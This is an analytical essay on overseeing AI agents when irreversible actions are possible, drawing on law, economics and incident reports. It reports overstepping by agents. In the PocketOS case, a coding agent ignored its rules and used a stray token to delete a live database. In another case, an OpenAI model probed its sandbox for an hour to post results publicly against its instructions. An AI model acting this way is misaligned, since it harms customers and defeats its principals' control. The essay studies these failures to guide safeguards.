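# Irreversible steps and the limits of judging AI agents by their results

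## Judging an agent by its results, and harm that comes first

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that writes text and also acts on someone's behalf by searching files, running code, using login keys and calling outside services. An organisation using an agent can examine its steps before they happen, or let it choose its own methods and check only the result. Checking only the result takes less work and is enough for a great deal of what agents do. But it can't prevent harm from steps that do their damage before there is a result to check, such as signing a contract, leaking a file, causing an accident or spending a budget on the wrong thing.

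### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The fullest account of the deletion comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that a login detail did not fit. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. To delete anything it needed a token, a string of characters that gives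 a program access to an account, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but the token also carried the authority to delete. The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give commands to the service. The API required no confirmation. Nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the production database, which paying customers relied on. The volume's backups were deleted too, which is what happens whenever someone wipes a volume, according to Railway's documentation page *Backups*. The newest copy PocketOS could access was three months old.

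Within ten minutes Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive on the social network X, but the deletion was already over. On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations and the accounts of new customers were missing. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

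PocketOS had written rules against this in the agent's instructions, which prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model will generate such an account on request, after the fact. There is better evidence that the rules existed, but nothing outside the agent enforced them.

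Railway recovered the database, according to later sources that were closer to the event. One of its engineers, Abdelwahab, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is "back up with all their data". Crane announced the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces with the date 27 April, though he said only that Railway had recovered the data, without specifying "all". Both Crane and Railway's chief executive confirmed the recovery to ABC News, where Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that it took about thirty minutes, counted from when the two men were in direct contact. Other reports described an incomplete recovery. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* described a partial backup with significant gaps, and Techzine wrote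 that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of recent months. Both descriptions match an earlier post by Crane, written while Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

The recovery worked because Railway keeps what Abdelwahab calls disaster backups, stored offsite in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The deletion had spread through Railway's records and made backups look unavailable in the interface, so for about two days the loss looked permanent to the affected company.

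Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer sent the same command, deleted the wrong volume, and asked on the support forum for any snapshot at all. An employee replied that the command performs an "immediate, permanent deletion", and the thread records no recovery (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). Another customer later destroyed his data with a command inside the database and asked for the rescue that PocketOS had received. He was told that Railway could not help, because its safeguards covered the deletion of a volume and his volume was intact (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Railway has since changed the command, so that the API now holds a deleted volume for 48 hours before erasing it, as the company's dashboard already did (Railway, 2026, *Undoable volume deletes*).

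Whether a deletion is irreversible can therefore depend on what a third party has stored, whether its staff look for it, and how the data was deleted. Neither Crane nor the agent had this information on the Friday afternoon. Someone deciding beforehand whether a step needs review can count only on recovery they have reason to expect, which rules out a copy nobody knows about. Recovering the data also could not undo Saturday's disruption at the rental counters. In other cases, recovery may not be possible at all. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent had wiped a finished season from a production server and that the season could not air.

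### Terms, and the order of events

An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools on behalf of a *principal*, the person or organisation that bears the consequences. Here the principal was PocketOS, although its clients bore a good share of the consequences. Economists also use the word "agent" for employees and managers, who are called human agents below.

*Judging by results* means overseeing an agent by measuring what it delivered, without examining the steps it took. In *prior review*, a person or program examines a proposed step before the agent takes it and can stop it. An *irreversible step* is an action that nobody can undo, or that can be undone only by accepting a loss close to the one it caused.

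Watching an agent while it works falls under neither kind of oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how to hand tasks to AI systems, distinguishes outcome-level monitoring, which validates final results afterwards, from process-level monitoring, which tracks intermediate states and methods while the task runs. Process-level monitoring gives the principal more information, but logging each step as it happens doesn't stop any of them. Someone reading a perfect live log of the PocketOS deletion would have had nine seconds to intervene.

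Any single step an agent takes can be described as a sequence. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a volume, and then sends the command. If the step was wrong, harm follows. Later, someone measures the result by looking at what the agent delivered or by discovering that something is missing. Someone then responds, perhaps by repairing the damage, adding a rule or ending a contract.

Prior review has to happen between the proposal and the action, but it is easy to build a system with no gap between them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates the steps up to the action into three events, which are the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. If a model writes "process the refund", that output is only information. It becomes a decision when a planning component adopts it as its next step, and an action only when a tool runs with credentials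 that can move money. Each event can have its own control, such as limits on what the planner may decide or what the credentials permit. If a system passes the model's text straight to a tool as a command, the three events become one, and the book concludes that such a system has no governance at all.

The control on credentials could still have protected PocketOS, but it failed too. Crane complains that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did have tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the form for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious.

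*Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a paper on decisions that people and AI systems share in companies, divides the same events into trigger, decision and execution. It allows for a control after the decision (prior review), after the execution (judging by results), or at both points.

Harm can occur at any point in this sequence. If an agent writes a faulty market report, the damage begins when somebody relies on it, which may be weeks later, so a reader who checks the report on delivery can catch the fault before it does harm. The database deletion did its damage immediately. Crane's ten-minute response time would have been excellent for the market report but was too slow for the database. A check on results can therefore protect the principal only if it comes before the harm, and measuring results faster helps only if some time passes between the action and the harm.

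### Why organisations judge by results anyway

Even after cases like this one, a principal cannot practically approve every step, because agents take too many steps too quickly. Abdelwahab observes that agents on Railway's platform move faster than human users and take more turns. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds and a reviewer needs one minute to understand each step, the principal needs six reviewers per agent, all working without a pause, and loses most of what the agent was supposed to save. Watching without approving takes less effort but still takes some, so *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends process-level monitoring for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the outcome.

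When an agent knows more than the principal, the principal would have another reason to judge it by its results even if reviewing its steps took no time or money. The principal often delegates a task because the agent can find a better way of doing it. A reviewer who knows less than the agent will stop some good steps because they look odd and approve some bad ones because they look familiar. Judging the result avoids this, since the principal needs to know only what a good result looks like.

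The argument from knowledge is much older than AI agents. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how organisations survive when the people who make the decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, as in a large company with salaried managers and scattered shareholders. Part of their answer is specific knowledge, their term for detailed information that is costly to pass from one person to another. In a complex organisation this knowledge is spread across all levels, and moving it to the owners would cost too much, so the organisation gives the decisions to the people who have it. Because those people are then spending other people's money, the organisation needs some way to control them.

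### Four stages of a decision

Fama and Jensen describe that control by dividing a decision into four stages. *Initiation* is proposing how to use resources or what terms to set in contracts. *Ratification* is choosing which proposals to carry out, and *implementation* is carrying out the ones chosen. *Monitoring* is measuring how the decision makers performed and rewarding them accordingly. The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen group as decision management. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control. Their central claim is that where managers do not bear the financial risk of their decisions, the organisations that survive separate management from control, so that nobody has exclusive rights over both for the same decision. A board of directors exercises both parts of decision control when it approves a chief executive's merger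 plan and later sets her pay.

Fama and Jensen make an exception for small firms where one or a few people hold all the relevant knowledge. There, it is efficient for the same people to propose, approve and carry out decisions. The firm is protected because these people also own it, so a bad decision costs them their own money. An AI agent has no wealth to lose, so this protection is missing. If Fama and Jensen are right about people, their reasoning supports separate control for AI agents even in a company as small as PocketOS.

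The agent both initiated and implemented the deletion that Friday, and no one else ratified it. Under the written rules, the agent was not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them, which left it to judge its own proposal. Monitoring was prompt but came after the loss.

A principal who judges an agent only by results keeps monitoring, which comes after the act, but gives up ratification, which comes before it. Fama and Jensen offer limited help in deciding when that is a mistake. They treat ratification and monitoring as a pair and do not ask what happens to an organisation that has only one. Their evidence is also indirect. They find similar arrangements in corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds and savings banks, and nonprofits, and infer that these arrangements help organisations survive, but they do not measure how much loss ratification prevents.

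In Fama and Jensen's example of a mutual savings bank, depositors can withdraw their money whenever they dislike how the managers run the bank. This threat is so strong a check on managers that the board matters less than a corporation's. The board's remaining job is largely to guard against fraud and outright theft, against which the right to withdraw offers little protection. Fama and Jensen do not explain why, but one reason may be that the money is already gone by the time depositors see cause to leave.

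Ratification may not always be done by humans. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes two functions that AI agents may soon exercise in AI development. Direction-setting, the choice of research questions and experiments, corresponds closely to initiation. Authorization, the final decision on whether to go ahead, is the same as ratification. In the paper's extreme case, an agent with both functions could approve the release of other agents that tests would have shown to be unsafe. A program can still provide real prior review, as long as the agent whose step is under review does not control the program.

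A principal cannot ratify every step an agent takes, for the same reasons that organisations judge by results, but good results are a poor guide to which steps can go unratified. Suppose the guess at PocketOS had been right and the volume had held only test data. The credential problem would have disappeared, the task would have been done, and a check on results would have recorded a success. But the agent would have taken the same step, on the same information, with a token it was never meant to use. Which of an agent's steps need ratification however good the results turn out to be?

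## When results are enough and when they come too late

Whether a principal can leave a step unratified depends on what measuring the result afterwards can still achieve. Measurement can show who lost what, so that someone can compensate them. It can deter people from causing losses, because they expect to pay for them. It can also help the principal keep the agents that deliver, and teach people what went wrong.

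When the harm cannot be undone, compensation works only in part. Money makes up for a wasted budget fairly well, but it can't make a leaked file secret again, and somebody has to have the money. Selecting and teaching still work, but only on later steps. Deterrence looks more promising because a threat influences people before they act, and if it prevents the harm, it doesn't matter that the harm would have been permanent. But deterrence only works on someone who has something to lose.

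### Before the act, after the act, or after the harm

Lawmakers also have to choose when to step in. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Shavell (2003) describes three points at which authorities can intervene. They can prevent an act, punish it whether or not it does harm, or wait for the harm and then make the person responsible pay. Shavell writes about people and firms, so the third column below applies his scheme to a case he did not consider.

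| Time | Example from law | Counterpart for an AI agent | What favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | Fencing in a reservoir so that nobody pollutes it | Prior review of a deletion | The overseer can recognise the danger, prevention is cheap, and later sanctions would be too rare or too small |
| After the act, with or without harm | Fining a hotel that has no sprinklers, although there was no fire | Withdrawing an agent's login keys because its log shows a forbidden step that did no damage | The overseer can judge the act, but the actor could not pay for the full harm |
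| After the harm | Damages for a car accident | Judging by results | The actor knows the risks better than the overseer, is easy to identify, and can pay |

The choice depends partly on who knows more about the danger. If the state has no idea how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, it does better to wait for harm, which is evidence that the wire was dangerous. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the farmer does not, waiting is pointless, because the farmer cannot respond to a risk he does not know about. An AI agent and its principal often each know part of what matters. The agent may understand the code better, while the principal knows which data its customers depend on.

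Waiting for harm is also cheaper than policing behaviour, because most dangerous behaviour does no harm. Putting a police officer in every car would prevent a lot of bad driving, but at what Shavell calls an absurd expense. He guesses that if courts punished every careless act that might cause an accident, they would face at least a thousand times as many cases as they do now. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because their actions leave logs that a program can search for forbidden steps at far less than the cost of a court case. A principal can therefore afford to act on dangerous steps that happened to do no damage, though only after the agent has taken them.

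The law regulates fire safety and nuclear power before harm occurs. Shavell argues that this is because a cinema fire can do more harm than the owner could ever pay for, and because victims of a radiation leak may never be able to prove what caused their cancer. Regulators then have to decide what counts as dangerous, and they mostly stick to what they can judge with confidence. They require sprinklers and marked exits, but they don't usually regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. Shavell calls this part of his argument "frankly conjectural". He explains why existing laws might make sense but doesn't test whether other laws would do worse. A principal choosing which steps to review in advance could also focus on those it can judge with confidence.

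### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose that an act causes harm *h* and that the authorities catch and punish the person responsible with probability *p*. Someone who cares only about average gains and losses will compare the gain from the act with the expected sanction, which is *p* times the sanction *s*. To make that person take the whole harm into account, the expected sanction must equal the harm:

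*p* × *s* = *h*, so *s* = *h* / *p*.

If a harm of 1,000 is detected a quarter of the time, the sanction has to be 4,000 for the expected penalty to equal the harm. With a sanction of 1,000, the expected penalty would be only 250. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this formula, harm divided by the chance of detection, to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. They add that a smaller sanction is enough for people who dislike risk, since the chance of a heavy penalty bothers them more than its average suggests.

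The formula stops working when the sanction exceeds what the person owns. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of someone with assets of 5,000 who can gain 100 from a harmful act and has a 1% chance of being caught. Even a fine that took everything he owns would make the expected sanction only 50, so no fine can deter him.

A sanction on the act itself can deter people who have too little wealth to be deterred by a sanction on the harm. Suppose an act brings a gain of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. If courts wait for the harm, the threat deters only people with at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. If courts impose a sanction every time someone commits the act, the threat deters anyone with at least 50 to lose.

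### An agent that cannot pay

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if he can't pay what a court orders. According to *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a person with assets of 30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of 100,000 like one that creates a liability of 30,000, because he loses 30,000 either way.

In Shavell's model, a person chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and spending more makes an accident less likely. If an accident has probability *p*(*x*) and does harm *h*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a person who is indifferent to risk, must pay for any accident he causes, and has assets *y* smaller than *h* will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. The less he owns, the less care he takes, and below a certain level of assets he takes none. He may also take up activities he should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electricity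 company with assets of a hundred million dollars that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

An AI agent owns nothing, so *y* is zero and only the cost of care remains in the calculation. That cost is lowest when the agent takes no care. An agent may still be careful because its developer trained it to be, but not to protect its savings. The developer can retrain the agent or the principal can replace it, which may prevent another loss but doesn't compensate for the one that has already happened.

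Somebody else therefore has to be liable. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties who have assets and can control the injurer, as the law already does with employers. For AI agents, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, as a model for holding liable those who design, deploy and supervise the agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two other legal claims against developers, products liability for a defective design and unjust enrichment, under which a court takes away profits made at other people's expense. But it finds no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents, so a principal deciding today cannot count on the vendor to pay.

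*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that holding a human principal accountable deters nothing if preventing the harm was impracticable. It proposes putting agents inside limited-liability companies, which would at least give victims someone to sue, though the limit on liability brings back a version of Shavell's problem. Where the owner can prevent the harm, liability gives the owner a reason to control the agent's steps in advance, so deterrence works through prior review and cannot replace it. Even without the threat of a lawsuit, PocketOS had reason enough to control the agent because it could lose its own database, but it had not done so effectively.

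### A clean record of bad steps

Selecting agents by their results has a different weakness, which is that a step can be a terrible bet and still turn out well almost every time. Suppose an agent has found a shortcut that gains the principal 5,000 with probability 0.98 and loses 1,000,000 with probability 0.02. Its expected value is

0.98 × 5,000 − 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 4,900 − 20,000 = −15,100.

If the agent takes the shortcut ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. So the principal will usually see a gain of 50,000 and no losses, even though the shortcut loses an average of 15,100 per attempt.

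That record should reassure the principal very little. If the principal initially thought the shortcut was equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry this 2% risk, ten successes should raise the probability that it is safe only from 50% to 55%. The shortcut breaks even when the risk of the large loss is about 0.5%, and the principal would need about 600 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than that. If the true risk is 2%, the first loss comes on average at the fiftieth attempt.

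Comparing agents makes the problem worse. If a hundred agents each take the shortcut ten times, about 82 will have perfect records and gains of 50,000. They will all outrank a careful agent that refused the shortcut and earned nothing from it. A principal who keeps the best performers will therefore keep agents that take the shortcut.

In tests of real systems, agents have taken bad steps and still produced good results. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to each of 11 models. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 12.8% of those successful runs the agent also changed something it had no authority to change. A check on the final state would have counted all of these runs as successes. Unclear instructions explain much of this overstepping, since agents often acted when they should have asked. On the 156 tasks with clear instructions, the share of successful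 runs with an unauthorized change was 4.1% (uncertainty range 2.2% to 6.4%).

Other counts are higher, but they include milder faults. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents by Levy and colleagues in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a breach of policy. But breaking a rule is not always harmful. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores, and the most common fault it described was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade. This happened in 128 of 140 runs by Anthropic's Claude and need not have changed the outcome. The 4.1% is a better guide to hidden damage, although a principal could presumably reverse some of those changes.

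### Outcome bias

People who know how a decision turned out also find it hard to judge the decision fairly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 20 students rated 15 cases of medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this case twice, far apart in the questionnaire, once with the operation succeeding and once with the patient dying.

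The students gave the physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the average difference was 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still rated the successful decisions higher.

The students might have suspected that a physician whose patient survived had known something extra. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate bets on a fair roulette wheel, using a scale from −30 to 30. A man who preferred an 80% chance of $300 to a certain $200 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

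The last experiment comes closest to a principal's position. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. The participants were then asked whether they would let that student choose again. Among those told of two wins, 18 became more willing and one became less willing. Among those told of two losses, five became more willing and 20 less. The others did not change their minds. For some participants, the losing student had chosen better. This student had first drawn a black card from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, which was a good reason to switch to the ordinary deck. The winning student had drawn a red card from the same deck and switched anyway, giving up a deck that now looked promising.

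The first experiment had only twenty students, but its result has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The effect was large, at 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. Unlike the students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count, but the 44 who thought they shouldn't also showed the bias. Nobody in either study rated an AI agent's decisions, so we don't know how strong the bias is in that case.

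Baron and Hershey name two situations in which a sensible judge would use outcomes as evidence: when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, and when there is a series of similar decisions, so that the judge can learn about the odds from each outcome. Both are common with AI agents, which often know more about a task than the principal and may repeat a step thousands of times. If a step fails often and each failure does little harm, the principal can soon tell from its results whether it is a good one. The shortcut with the 2% risk fails too rarely for that, and its first failure costs a million.

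### Where results are enough

Judging an agent by its results can be enough when the stakes are small. If both amounts in the shortcut were divided by a thousand, it would gain 5 or lose 1,000. It would still be a bad bet, and the principal would still wait about fifty attempts for the first loss. But the average net loss by then would be 755, which may be less than the price of having someone review fifty steps. With the original amounts, it would be 755,000. Large losses can also be acceptable if the principal can repair them. For example, a programmer who keeps every earlier version of a file can let an agent rewrite it and look only at the finished work.

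Insurance lets a principal absorb a wider range of losses discovered only afterwards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums based on risk bring expected losses forward and spread them over time, so a firm pays for a risky practice before anything goes wrong. But firms with few assets have little reason to buy this insurance. If the person with 30,000 insures against a liability of 100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

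Insurance can also make people careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens it otherwise. An insurer of AI agents might be fairly well placed to observe this, since it could ask to see the agents' logs and the permissions on their login keys, but a payout would not make a leaked file private again.

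The best argument for learning from results is that a developer can use one loss to correct every copy of an agent at once, whereas a company that finds out why one employee made a mistake has to train the others one by one. If 10,000 agents would each have made the same mistake at a cost of 1,000, and the first loss leads to a correction for all of them, the correction saves almost 10 million. Something like this followed the PocketOS deletion, when Railway made the same command safer for all its customers. But an earlier customer's loss had not led to that change in time to help PocketOS. One loss prevents others only if somebody learns from it and makes the correction before the next agent repeats the mistake.

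### Counting the harm in the score

If a check on results misses the damage an agent does along the way, an obvious remedy is to include that damage in the score. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if the agent reaches the right final state but breaks mandatory rules. Its scoring method rejects such a run, however well it scores elsewhere.

This is a clear improvement in training and testing, where the database is a copy and nobody suffers if an agent deletes it. A penalty in training also avoids the problem of the agent that cannot pay, because the penalty is only a number and a developer can make it as large as *h*/*p* requires. However, no formula guarantees that the trained agent will respond to it as a person would to a fine. The score can cover only the harms that its designers thought of, and how well it covers them depends on how closely the test resembles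 the real work.

In real work the remedy is weaker. Suppose the principal deducts 1,000,000 from an agent's score whenever the shortcut fails. The average will be right over thousands of attempts, but 82% of ten-step records will contain no failure and therefore no deduction. The principal could instead deduct the expected loss of 20,000 every time the agent takes the shortcut. Then even a successful attempt scores −15,000, and the problem is visible immediately. But to set that deduction, the principal must already know how large and how likely the loss is, and could have used that knowledge to stop the shortcut in the first place. With either deduction, if the first attempt is one of the 2% that fail, the million is lost before the score changes.

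## Contracts, disclosures, accidents and spent resources

How much a principal can recover after a bad step depends largely on who has to cooperate. Leaving a contract takes the other party's consent or a rule of law that allows it. The principal may not be able to identify everyone who has a leaked document. An accident can damage other people's systems, which their owners then have to repair. A seller may see no reason to return the principal's money.

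Often the best available remedy is *compensation*, a later action, such as a refund, that makes up for part of a step's effect without restoring the earlier state. Withdrawing can also be expensive. The *exit cost* of a step is what the principal must pay to get out of it.

### Contracts

A contract exists once one side accepts the other's offer, even if no human is watching. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Under the Act, if a company sets its computer to order goods whenever stocks run low, each order counts as the company's own act, even if nobody looked at it.

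UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, has written similar rules into its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states can copy into their own legislation. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the text, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote. Under Article 5, the lack of human review is not enough on its own to make a contract invalid. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who a program's action is attributed to. Without such an agreement, it is attributed to the person who uses the program for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

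Under UNCITRAL's *Guide to Enactment*, a court can identify that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The person does not need to have known what the system was doing. The guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of whatever the system produces. The Model Law leaves open any claim the business may have against the system's supplier, but that is a separate dispute, and the contract stands in the meantime.

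### Trades that nobody could take back

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a cryptocurrency exchange could reverse trades that no human had chosen to make. Quoine ran the exchange and also supplied most of the offers on it, using a program that followed prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which then stopped placing orders. The remaining offers dwindled. Six days later, the exchange's software calculated from the few left that two customers might be unable to repay their loans. To pay off the loans, it automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether on their behalf at the best price available.

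The best price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its software normally based its prices on the offers on the exchange, but its programmer had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to use when there were too few. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments.

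Quoine was able to reverse the trades in its records, but doing so breached its contract with B2C2. It had told customers in its terms that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible", and the terms made no exception for Quoine. Quoine had warned on a separate web page that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that it could not add this to the contract by posting a page without alerting its customers. Even as part of the contract, the warning would not have helped Quoine, because it covered values that a faulty system had got wrong, and the programs on both sides had placed the orders their designers intended.

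So an engineer can tell a principal whether the system permits a contract to be reversed, but the principal also has to ask whether they have a right to reverse it, which an engineer can't answer.

### Mistake

Quoine also argued that the trades rested on a mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew about it. If the other side merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

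The two customers did believe that they would pay close to the market price. The majority of the judges treated this as a wrong assumption about the circumstances, that the exchange would work properly, rather than a mistake about the terms. They cited an English case in which an employee got the date of a ship's unloading wrong and so settled a shipping claim for the wrong amount. The other side noticed the error and kept quiet, but the settlement still bound the employee's company.

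An agent that orders 5,000 software licences because it misread a staff list would probably leave its principal in the same position. The contract is for 5,000 licences, which is the number the agent meant to order. Its mistake was in its reason for ordering them, which is not part of the contract.

The judges also had to decide what it means for a party to know about a mistake when programs make the contract. They looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2, and had not foreseen the failure at Quoine. The judges did not count his email the next morning because he sent it after the trades.

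One of the five judges, Mance, disagreed. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades were anything but a gross error. B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as a human looked at the trades, so he would have let Quoine reverse them. In his view, the majority's test allows traders to keep windfalls that an honourable trader would expect to give up.

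Mance's test would better protect principals whose agents make absurd deals, but it is the minority view. The majority's test was designed for programs that always produce the same output from the same input. An agent built on a language model doesn't work like that, and its developer may never have thought about the price it offers. A court could look instead at what the principal knew when writing the agent's instructions, but the Singapore Court of Appeal did not have to decide whether courts should.

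The optional Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to Mance's approach. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on a program's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL aimed this rule mainly at AI systems, because their output is hard to predict.

If an agent offers a new car for one dollar, the buyer should suspect a mistake, and Article 8 would probably release the seller. A price 15% below the usual one would give the buyer no reason for suspicion. The article therefore helps with obvious errors but leaves the principal to bear ordinary ones. Some of UNCITRAL's drafters thought that existing law was sufficient and that a special rule might interfere with it, so each state can decide whether to include the article. Even where a state includes it, the parties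 can agree to exclude it, and a clause like Quoine's "irreversible" might count as such an agreement.

### Other ways out of a contract

A principal can sometimes escape a contract made by a human agent by showing that the agent had no authority to make it and that the other side had no good reason to think otherwise. It is doubtful how far this defence extends to software. UNCITRAL regards automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own, and its Model Law attributes a tool's actions to its user, though it does not displace the law of agency. If a principal tells an AI agent to spend no more than 1,000 and it signs a contract for 10,000, a limit the seller knew nothing about is unlikely to release the principal.

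The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* reproduces the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rule on errors as state law. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from a company's automated system can cancel if the system gave him no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. He must also notify the company promptly once he learns of the error, return or destroy what he received, and not have benefited from it.

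This rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine. A company cannot use it to back out of an order when its own agent orders 1,000 items instead of 100. The rule also creates a risk for a company whose agent sells to the public. If the agent never asked customers to confirm their orders, they can back out of mistaken ones, and the company cannot remove that right in its terms. The company can avoid this risk by adding a confirmation screen.

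Another part of the rule can help the principal. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting transmission errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel an order containing an error that would have been caught if the other had followed it too. A principal could therefore agree with a regular supplier that their systems will compare every order as sent with the order as received.

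The most dependable way out of a contract is a cancellation right that the principal negotiated in advance. The majority in *Quoine* noted that the parties had chosen to trade automatically and had not bargained for a right to review or cancel the resulting contracts. Such a right also limits the loss. If an agent signs a one-year contract for a useless service at 1,000 a month, the principal loses 12,000 without a cancellation right, but only 3,000 with a right to cancel on three months' notice. With a 14-day right to withdraw free of charge, the principal may lose nothing, provided somebody discovers the contract within those 14 days.

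A contract binds the principal as soon as the offer is accepted, but much of the money may still be unspent. The other party can often release the principal cheaply if it has not started work or turned down other customers. The price usually rises as it does more work and turns down more customers.

### Disclosures

A disclosure does harm when someone who should not have the information reads it. Deleting the copy stops more people from reading it, but does not undo the harm from those who already have.

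OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a disclosure by an OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods. In an internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging app. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its environment was meant to block this kind of outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one.

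OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several contestants had already read it and used the idea in their own entries, and OpenAI could not remove it from their work. OpenAI lists six successive world records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, that cite the post. One of those entries came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

The harm here was probably small, because the contest is public and OpenAI named the method in its own account. But if the model had posted customers' medical records, closing the post would have been just as late, and its readers would still have known what the records contained.

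Even if a disclosure is removed quickly, someone may already have read it. Suppose readers arrive at a public page independently and at random, at an average of six an hour. The chance that nobody has read it after *t* hours is e^(−6*t*), which is 37% after ten minutes, 5% after half an hour and about 0.25% after an hour. A principal who discovers the disclosure the next day should assume that someone has read it, even if nobody has complained.

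How much of a leak a principal can repair depends on the kind of information. If an agent publishes a password, the principal can make it worthless by replacing it, perhaps within minutes, but also has to find out whether anyone used it before then. A planned product announcement stops being secret on the announcement date, so the principal loses at most the remaining period of secrecy. A person can't replace a leaked diagnosis, and can change a leaked home address only by moving house.

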